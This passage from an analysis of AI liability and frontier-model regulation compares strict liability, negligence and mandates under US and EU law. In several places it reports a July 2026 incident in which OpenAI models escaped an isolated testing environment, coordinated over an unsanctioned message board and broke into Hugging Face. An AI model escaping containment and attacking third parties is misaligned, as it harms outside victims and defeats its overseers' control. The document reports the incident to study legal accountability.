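Weil compares two ways to make developers pay for the externality, a tax and liability. A tax is better for a problem like climate change because regulators can measure carbon dioxide emissions but cannot trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil expects the reverse for AI. Regulators cannot easily put a price on the risk from one training decision, but people should often be able to trace an injury to a particular system. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less hopeful about tracing. If a criminal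 uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, and the model's developer, a company that modified the model and a user may all have contributed.

After a large disaster, judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate, and no company can pay more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues see these limits as an obvious reason for regulation. Weil would instead change the law of damages so that developers pay extra after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. His proposal depends on such near misses happening before a catastrophe does.

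They also disagree about who can judge the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry, as Ball does, that judges and juries lack the technical knowledge to decide whether a developer was careful. Weil answers that this is a reason to prefer strict liability to negligence, and that a jury at least knows more than a regulator did beforehand, because it can study how a particular system failed. This is a good reply for ordinary damages but less persuasive for Weil's extra damages because, as Weil acknowledges, the jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

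Even if courts judge accurately, liability cannot correct a developer's optimism before an accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the most enthusiastic developers may be those who most underestimate the danger. Suppose the follower in the example wrongly believes that the accident has a 1% chance without safeguards and a 0.25% chance with them. It expects the safeguards to save only $75 million under strict liability, or $100 million under negligence, and skips them under either rule. A mandate would require the safeguards whatever the follower believed. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer, a more cautious company, also has to judge the risk.

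Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability would stop releases that do more good than harm, because developers cannot charge for all the good they do. Weil would reward those benefits directly through grants, tax credits and prizes, and considers letting developers impose risks on strangers a badly targeted subsidy. Weil also argues that regulation would hold back at least as much innovation as strict liability for the same reduction in risk, since some rules will be too strict and others too lax. Weil bases that comparison on how he expects regulators to behave and gives no measurements from AI or any other industry.

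The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Both favour legislation to clarify liability, and Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with election interference, developers that move abroad, or defence against foreign governments' hackers. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gives each side some support. It was a non-catastrophic warning of the kind Weil's approach needs, and investigators traced it to one company. But OpenAI itself reported that its models were responsible, and the victim of a less candid developer might not have learned who was responsible.

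### Costs to the people liability is meant to protect

Many legal scholars favour strict liability for AI because a model's decisions are so opaque that plaintiffs will often be unable to prove negligence or a defect. Geistfeld (2026), a law professor at New York University, objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that they have left out the cost of insurance. Geistfeld points out that people often already have health insurance or another policy that covers their injuries. If developers must insure against the same injuries, they will raise their prices to cover the second policy. Strict liability could then leave the people it protects worse off, even if it made AI safer.

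Suppose strict liability would prevent $10 million of injuries a year among a developer's customers but add $25 million a year to the cost of insuring them, leaving them $15 million a year worse off. The extra cost would be smaller if health insurers recovered their spending from developers' insurers and lowered their own premiums. Geistfeld's argument is strongest when the people at risk are the people who buy the product. The victims of the $10 billion accident may never buy anything from the follower, and charging the follower's customers more helps make the price reflect the risk. The victims' own policies probably would not cover most of such a large loss.

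Liability can also discourage useful products. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied medical implants after a sudden rise in lawsuits against the companies that supplied their materials. Around 1990 a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, and patients sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Litigation over silicone breast implants followed, and large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that after 1990 implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. They found no significant fall in the suppliers' own polymer patents.

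Comparing the two groups helps rule out causes that affected all medical devices, such as a general fall in research spending. But the study counts patents, so it cannot show whether patients lost good implants or avoided dangerous ones. It is also better evidence about suppliers who cannot predict whether courts will hold them liable than about strict liability itself. DuPont won nearly all its cases, but defending them cost far more than the company had earned from the Teflon.

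Unlike DuPont, a frontier developer would be leaving its main business, so it is unlikely to abandon the market altogether. It might still refuse to serve hospitals or small medical startups if the fees were tiny compared with the possible damages. Less liability may not always mean more innovation, however. Another study by Galasso and Luo, published in 2017, found that American state laws limiting doctors' and hospitals' liability were followed by less patenting of medical devices, perhaps because healthcare providers had less reason to buy safer equipment.

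### Harm without a human instruction

The Hugging Face break-in is a real case of models doing harm that nobody asked for. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by the evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in negligence, it would have to show that a reasonable developer would have contained the models better. OpenAI could reply that it had tried to isolate the testing environment. Future defendants will find it harder to argue that such an escape was unforeseeable.

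Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would avoid the argument about containment, and it would fit the facts fairly well because the models were still under OpenAI's control. Product liability would fit badly because OpenAI was testing the models and had not sold them. If a customer instead bought an agent and told it to make money, and the agent hacked into bank accounts, product liability would probably be the more natural of the two claims, provided the court treated the agent as a product.

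Under either form of strict liability, Hugging Face would still need to show damage that the court would compensate. The cost of investigating a break-in and changing passwords may count as purely financial loss, and a court that refuses to compensate such loss will refuse under any standard of liability.

### Misuse by a criminal

When someone uses a model to write a computer worm, the criminal is responsible but may be impossible to find or have no money, so the victims have reason to sue the developer. Under negligence, a court will first ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would let a jury hear the case, since AI companies themselves warn of serious misuse. Other courts might not. Courts in different American states have disagreed about whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings, and some have protected manufacturers even when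 the misuse was foreseeable.

If the case does reach a jury, the leader's filter is valuable evidence. A follower that sold access to the same capabilities without a filter left out a precaution that would probably have stopped the criminal. A plaintiff would find it harder to win against a company that released its model's weights, because the criminal could have removed any filter, so the company can argue that installing one would have made no difference. The plaintiff would have to argue that releasing the weights was itself careless.

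Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a developer could still argue that a criminal's choice to misuse its model breaks the chain of causation. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute's proposal makes a developer that releases weights liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or modified version. A follower would then have to account for the risk that users remove its filter. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the harm was foreseeable, which would bring back part of the dispute over causation.

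### Harm that nobody can trace

Neither rule helps much when a criminal uses an unknown model to steal someone's bank login. Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness but must still identify the model that caused the harm. If victims could trace the accident in the worked example to the follower only a quarter of the time, the safeguards would save the follower $75 million under strict liability and $100 million under negligence, so it would skip them under either rule.

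Courts have occasionally divided untraceable harm among all the companies that might have caused it. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that caused cancer in some daughters, to recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The manufacturers had all sold essentially the same drug, but AI models differ in how well their developers have protected them, so the same approach could reward free-riding. If a follower's unfiltered model caused harm, a careful leader with 60% of the market would pay 60% of the damages, while the follower, with 5%, would pay 5%. Dividing the damages according to each model's likely contribution would be fairer, but it would require evidence about each model's role, which is missing when the harm can't be traced.

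### The law in the United States

The Trump administration has treated existing liability law as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing law more effective than new rules. Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, 2026, the president's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

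Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. According to Eastland, there are few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business that used the model. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, but nobody would be responsible under existing law.

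Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that state tort law is flexible enough to provide some accountability (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). But he also proposed that Congress go further and impose strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). The administration is thus right that developers already face some legal risk, but a follower willing to gamble can reasonably hope to win in court.

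Two proposals from October 2026 would set different standards. One of them, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the federal hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This standard is close to negligence, but violations could also lead to prison. The "should have known" test matters for free-riding because a follower could not escape liability simply by never testing its model. People or businesses that operate an agent would be held to a recklessness standard. The bill is about hacking, so it would not apply to a follower whose model helped someone make a nerve agent.

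Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act takes the strict approach. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. In the worked example, a developer that installed the safeguards would still expect to pay $100 million under strict liability, so it would have a reason to look for better safeguards that it would not have under the Hawley–Murphy standard.

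An earlier proposal, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee emphasises in its summary that the bill does not require particular safety steps. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before deploying their systems there. That would make it easier to sue a follower based abroad, although a plaintiff who won might still have trouble collecting damages.

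### The law in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that has divided American courts. A manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and the defect causes death, injury, or damage to private property or data.

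The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They must presume the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the harm.

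A manufacturer can usually escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The European Court of Justice has interpreted "knowledge" in the previous directive's version of the defence to mean the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A follower could not claim ignorance of a danger that a leader had already described in published research. But a developer has less reason to search for undiscovered dangers, so the directive keeps some of the weakness of negligence.

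It also leaves out some likely victims of AI accidents. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to recover losses from a break-in. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. The liability of open-weight followers will therefore depend heavily on how courts treat a company that gives away a model's weights and sells services around them.

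The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence under national law. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses, and individuals whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive, must still rely on rules that differ between member states.

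## Safety obligations before deployment

Unlike liability, a mandate applies before a model has harmed anyone. How much it changes a follower's behaviour depends on what it requires. Some mandates require little more than a published plan, while others keep a model off the market until a regulator approves it.

### Four kinds of mandate

A disclosure mandate requires a developer to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. This prevents a follower from hiding what it does, but the follower can still comply while taking few precautions, as long as it discloses this honestly. In the worked example, the follower could announce that it will decide case by case whether safeguards are worth buying, and then release its model with a 4% chance of the accident. The announcement might lose it some business, since a hospital choosing between two models may prefer the developer with the better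 plan, but the accident could also harm people who have no say in which model is used.

Other mandates require a process, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or hiring an outside auditor. Negligence law can encourage a follower to stay ignorant of its model's risks, and these mandates prevent that. But a follower that tests its model and discovers the 4% chance can still release it, unless the mandate also specifies what a developer must do after a bad result.

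A technical standard sets a level of safety that the model or the company must reach. For example, a regulator might require a filter to block 99% of the requests for help with nerve agents in a test set. If meeting the standard required the $200 million of safeguards, the follower could not lawfully release its model without them. It might still break the law to profit from an early release, hoping that the regulator wouldn't notice.

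Under an approval requirement, a developer cannot deploy a model until a regulator approves it, as with new medicines. A follower then gains no time by skipping safeguards. But careful developers have to wait too, and the regulator must know enough about each model to judge it.

### The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Three American states and the EU have enacted mandates for developers of the most advanced models. The states mainly require disclosure, and Illinois also requires a yearly audit. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks they find. None of the four laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, though a draft bill in the US Senate would let the government block some releases.

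| Law | Who has the main duties | Before release | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the model's risks | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, and file a disclosure statement | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
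| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Same as New York, with an independent audit every year | Attorney General, with the state's emergency management agency | Same as New York |
| EU, AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

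California's law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Large developers must publish a framework covering ten topics, including how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do about them and how they protect model weights from theft. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would also have required outside audits and, for some AI, a "kill switch".

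A developer must comply with its own framework, so a follower that promised the safeguards and then left them out would break the law. But the developer chooses what to promise. The law requires it to describe its approach to reducing risk but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Developers therefore have a small reason to promise less, since a demanding framework gives them more promises to break than a vague one. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, as long as the company explained the change.

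The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. This argument is good for a leader with strong commitments but weaker for a follower with weak ones.

New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, but they give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Illinois has a similar rule. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement works as a registration rather than a licence. A developer that fails to file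 in Illinois faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. New York may add stricter duties later, because its new office can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from making auditors' pay depend on the result. Auditors get access to unredacted documents, examine the developer's internal controls, and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. An audit could therefore expose a follower that broke its promises, but one that had promised little could pass.

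Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard because frontier model developers will operate nationwide, including in those states.

The EU's law requires more of developers. According to the European Commission, they must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks. A follower that found a 4% chance of the accident could not lawfully ignore it. But the Act does not specify how much the follower would have to reduce that chance, so the duty falls between a process mandate and a technical standard. Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice on how to comply.

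According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The Act also allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn. However, the Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so a follower can probably expect discussions before it is fined.

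### The penalties in the worked example

In the worked example, a follower obeys a mandate if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least $200 million. The threshold rises to $350 million if the follower is in a race and could gain $150 million by releasing early.

The state penalties are much too small to meet this condition. Even if California were certain to discover that the follower had left out safeguards promised in its framework, it would have to prove 200 violations to collect $200 million, or 350 to collect $350 million. New York and Illinois, which have a higher penalty for later violations, would have to prove 68 or 118. California's law does not define what counts as a single violation, so the Attorney General might argue that each day without the safeguards was a separate violation, but a court would have to agree.

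New York's original penalties were ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before an amendment cut them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At the old rates, eight violations would have been enough for the penalties to exceed the cost of the safeguards.

The state penalties are better suited to the duty to publish. If a framework and the accompanying reports cost $500,000 to prepare, a $1 million penalty is enough when the chance of detection is at least one half. Anyone can see that a document is missing from a website. An audit makes the state more likely to discover missing safeguards, but cannot make up for a small penalty. If auditing raised the chance of detection from 40% to 80%, the expected penalty for a first violation would only rise from $400,000 to $800,000.

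Fines in the EU can be much larger, but the maximum depends on the company's turnover. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the maximum fine when a developer breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. If a euro is worth a dollar, the fine can reach $200 million only for a company with a turnover of at least $6.7 billion, and $350 million only for one with at least $11.7 billion. A follower with a turnover of $1 billion would pay at most $30 million, though its model could do as much harm as a larger company's.

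Losing the European market would cost such a follower more. If the release is worth $1 billion and Europe accounts for a quarter of that, the loss is $250 million. This threat alone is enough to make the follower install the safeguards if the chance of detection is at least 80%. It would not be enough for the follower in the race, even if detection were certain and the Commission added the $30 million fine.

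The chance of detection may be well below 80%. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office caught only a quarter of violations, the penalty would have to be $800 million to outweigh the cost of the safeguards.

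Many companies obey laws with trivial fines because they want to keep the trust of customers, employees and governments. The state laws are therefore more effective than these calculations suggest, but mostly at companies that value their reputation for safety, which are already less likely to free-ride.

### Which followers escape

The laws identify the most advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold in the three states is 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. A developer can estimate a model's total before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply.

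But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and a follower can learn from methods the leader has published. Suppose a leader uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a follower later matches its model with 8 × 10²⁵. The state laws would cover only the leader, although both models could cause the same accident. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so its law would cover both. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers it as capable as those above.

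The states' revenue threshold exempts more followers from the main duties. A developer that passes the computing threshold but has annual revenue of $500 million or less must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It does not have to publish a safety framework or a risk assessment, and the civil penalties for breaking the publication and reporting rules apply only to large developers. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a conglomerate cannot avoid the main duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary. But the threshold is based on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing startup could release a frontier model months before those duties applied to it.

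California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the law's findings. They wrote that they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, which may require new legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

Revenue is a reasonable guide to risk for a company that sells access to its model, because fewer customers usually means fewer opportunities for misuse. But if a company gives its model's weights away, millions of people might use a model that earns it almost nothing, so revenue is a poor guide to the risk. The revenue threshold also tends to exempt the companies least able to pay damages, so a lagging developer with little money may have little to fear from either mandates or liability. Developers beyond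 a country's reach may escape both its mandates and its courts.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

The state laws also leave out most companies that adapt someone else's model for a particular use, such as medical advice, because adapting a model takes far less computing power than training one. A legislature might be tempted to regulate these adapters instead of the original developer, since they know more about how people will use the product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could reduce safety. Their model is a game with the following order of moves:

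1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the adapter or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The adapter chooses how much safety to add, and the companies share the revenue from the finished product.

Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

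Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5, because any further improvement would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the adapter only, slightly below the level the companies already reach. The developer knows that the adapter must make up any shortfall. If the developer contributes nothing, the adapter must spend about 0.240 to reach the floor. It receives 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer also receives 0.245 but spends nothing, so its profit rises from 0.1875. The developer therefore stops working on safety, and the final level falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

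Some weaker floors lower safety more. With an equal split, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a floor just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. Below 0.375 the floor has no effect, because the developer earns more by continuing to work on safety. A floor above 0.5 raises safety even if it applies only to the adapter, though the developer still leaves most of the work to the adapter when the floor is only slightly above 0.5.

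Laufer and colleagues also consider what happens if the companies choose the revenue split that maximises their combined profit. With the floor of 0.49, safety is again 0.49. The developer hardly reduces its effort in this case, but it takes about 88% of the revenue, and the adapter only breaks even.

If the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the adapter to reach 1, safety doubles and, with an equal split, each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would benefit from agreeing to these levels without a regulator, but the adapter would have a reason to break the agreement. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the adapter would maximize its profit by adding only 0.25, earning 0.3125 and leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer would foresee this and refuse to do the extra work. A floor for both companies solves this problem, which may help to explain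 why some companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in the simple version there is always some weak floor on the adapter that lowers safety, as long as both companies share the revenue. They find similar results in simulations where the companies also invest in performance. In one example with three adapters, a floor for the adapters alone made two of the three products less safe, and adding a floor for the developer prevented this.

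The result depends on the developer having some reason to invest in safety before the regulator acts, which in the model is that customers pay for it. Customers might well pay for a chatbot that gives reliable medical advice, so a weak rule for adapters could do harm there by leading the developer to cut its own safety effort. If the only victims are strangers and customers pay nothing to protect them, the developer has no effort to cut, and the rule cannot backfire in this way. The model also assumes that an adapter can supply whatever safety the developer leaves out, but an adapter cannot prevent the theft of the original weights from the developer's computers.

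The three states and the EU avoid the worst arrangement in the model by placing these duties on the original developer. The EU did so partly because general-purpose models form the basis for many other AI systems, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. But Laufer and colleagues find that regulating only the developer can also produce less safety than setting floors for both companies.

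### What regulators do not know

Setting a good floor requires knowledge that regulators may lack, since developers usually know more about their own models. A regulator that chooses the wrong safeguards makes every company pay for them. Suppose the follower has found a way to lower the chance of the accident from 4% to 1% for $120 million, but the law prescribes the $200 million safeguards. The law wastes $80 million and gives the follower no reason to look for anything better. Criminals might also learn to get around the prescribed filter, and every follower would still have to pay for it until the regulator changed the rule.

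Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, write that there is little consensus on how to make many AI systems safer, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. They use this mainly to argue against relying on insurers to choose safeguards, but concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties.

A regulator may not know whether a safety rule would help. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race for a prize so large that being first matters more than anything the companies earn along the way. Careless companies move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. If they move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, a rule helps only when the chance of a setback is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, a rule reduces welfare because the companies do better on average if all of them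 are careless. Most companies choose to be careful without a rule when the chance is above 78%. However, the model includes only the companies' own gains and losses. Including harm to the public would justify a rule at lower levels of risk.

A regulator can reduce the knowledge problem by requiring a result and leaving the method to the developer. The follower could then use its $120 million method, as long as the regulator could reliably test whether it worked. The regulator needs to know even less to impose disclosure and process mandates, but these let the follower release its model without effective safeguards.

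Regulators also do not need to be certain that a safeguard works. Suppose the $200 million safeguards would either prevent $300 million of expected harm, as intended, or do nothing. Requiring them is worthwhile if the chance that they work is at least two in three. If the accident would do $100 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, working safeguards would prevent $3 billion of expected harm, and a chance of about 7% would be enough.

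A developer's better knowledge helps little if it has no reason to act on it. Under strict liability, the safeguards save a follower with $2 billion in assets only $60 million, whether the accident does $10 billion or $100 billion of harm. The follower will leave them out even if it knows exactly how well they work.

Mandates therefore have the clearest advantage over liability when the right precaution is known and the harm is too large for the company to pay for. For example, building codes require fire exits before a nightclub opens because exits are known to save lives and the owner of a small club could not compensate the families of a hundred victims. Protecting model weights from theft may be similar, because many computer security methods are well established and a thief could remove the model's other safeguards. It is harder to write a good standard for keeping autonomous agents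 under control, as OpenAI found when its isolated testing environment failed in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Disclosure could help regulators learn which precautions work, which is why Schwarcz and Wolff support California's focus on reporting. They point out that companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, and that after more than two decades insurers still often lack good evidence about which defences work best.

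But the state laws define incidents so narrowly that regulators may miss useful warnings. A loss of control counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a developer might not have to report a similar one. EU regulators depend less on such reports because they can demand access to a model and test it themselves.

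## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Even a large company can be judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages it owes. A company with $3 billion in assets could pay for almost any ordinary lawsuit, but if it caused the $10 billion accident in the worked example, the victims would bear the $7 billion it couldn't pay.

### How thin assets weaken liability

The economic theory dates from the 1980s. Summers published *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* in 1983, and Shavell developed a more general model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell starts from the premise that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since either would take everything.

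A follower with $3 billion in assets treats the $10 billion accident as a $3 billion one. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $120 million without safeguards (4% of $3 billion) and $30 million with them (1%). The safeguards save it $90 million but cost $200 million, so it skips them, even if it is certain that a court would immediately hold it liable. It would need about $6.7 billion in assets for the 3-percentage-point reduction in risk to be worth $200 million.

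Summers and Shavell both found that the problem is milder under negligence. A careful follower owes nothing under that rule, so installing the safeguards saves it the full 4% of its assets, and $5 billion in assets is enough for it to install them. The table shows the assets the follower needs before it will install the safeguards, including in the race where an early release would bring in an extra $150 million.

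| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| No gain from releasing early | $6.7 billion | $5 billion |
| $150 million gain from releasing early | No amount is enough | $8.75 billion |

Under strict liability, the follower in the race would need to have $11.7 billion at stake, but the accident does only $10 billion of harm, so no amount is enough.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that negligence can lose its advantage when courts ask whether carelessness caused the accident. If courts excused the follower from paying for the one in four accidents that would have happened anyway, the safeguards would again save it only 3% of its assets, and the threshold would return to $6.7 billion.

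Money spent on safeguards is no longer available to victims, which gives a poor company a kind of discount on safety. A later paper with nearly the same title as Shavell's, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can lead to more care than a negligence rule when care costs money. But Trout notes that the discount matters little when accidents are unlikely. In this example, the discount is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, and it lowers the threshold under strict liability from about $6.7 billion to $6.6 billion.

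A judgment-proof company also has no reason to make a disaster smaller. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would cut the harm from the accident from $10 billion to $5 billion. With a 4% chance of an accident, the system is worth $200 million to society but nothing to the follower with $3 billion, which would lose everything either way.

Shavell adds that such companies take on too many risky activities. For example, a follower with $3 billion would release the model that would earn $250 million before the cost of safeguards and damages. It would use no safeguards and expect to make $130 million after damages, while society would expect to lose $150 million because the expected harm is $400 million.

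### Evidence from hazardous industries

If companies respond to this incentive, we would expect some to limit the assets they could lose in a lawsuit. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this behavior in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, which studies dangers such as toxic substances that make workers ill many years later. A large company can hand the dangerous step in production to a small one, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill, and will have little money even if it is still open. Ringleb and Wiggins ran regressions on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed, and linked the changes to substantial shifts in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

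That pattern fits the theory but does not prove it, since tougher liability also changes costs and prices and can attract new companies that intend to pay what they owe. Later evidence is mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times and found that adoption made toxic releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

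Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, had a cleaner test, a court ruling that changed when parent companies must pay for their subsidiaries' pollution. American law makes polluters pay to clean up the worst toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million and sometimes billions. If the polluter is an insolvent subsidiary, the government may try to collect from its parent. Courts in some parts of the country used to make parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to control it. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

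The ruling changed little where courts already used a narrow test, so Akey and Appel could compare plants there with plants whose parents had just gained protection. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, plants with newly protected parents released 5–9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. They also cut back on measures to reduce pollution from production by 15–17%. Output and employment did not change detectably, so the extra pollution evidently did not come from higher production.

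The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, because a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary can't pay. Trout also cites Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas wells as strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. None of this research concerns AI, and 5–9% is a modest change. But the ruling led companies to spend less on prevention even though it changed only who paid after a subsidiary became insolvent.

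A rich AI developer could do the same by releasing its riskiest model through a subsidiary with few assets. A court awarding damages will normally hold only the subsidiary liable, whereas the American states' revenue thresholds also count affiliates. Shavell suggests extending liability to parent companies that can control their subsidiaries' conduct, the kind of rule that *Bestfoods* narrowed.

### Which AI developers could pay?

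Trout asked which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have survived it. Trout put each company's net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and its market value in the trillions.

The startups were in a much weaker position. The table gives Trout's approximate figures, most of them from the first half of 2025.

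| Company | Annual revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Imbue | Under $10 million | $1 billion |
| Mistral | $30 million | $6 billion |
| xAI | $100 million | $80 billion |
| Scale AI | $900 million | $13 billion |
| Anthropic | $2 billion | $60 billion |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion | $300 billion |

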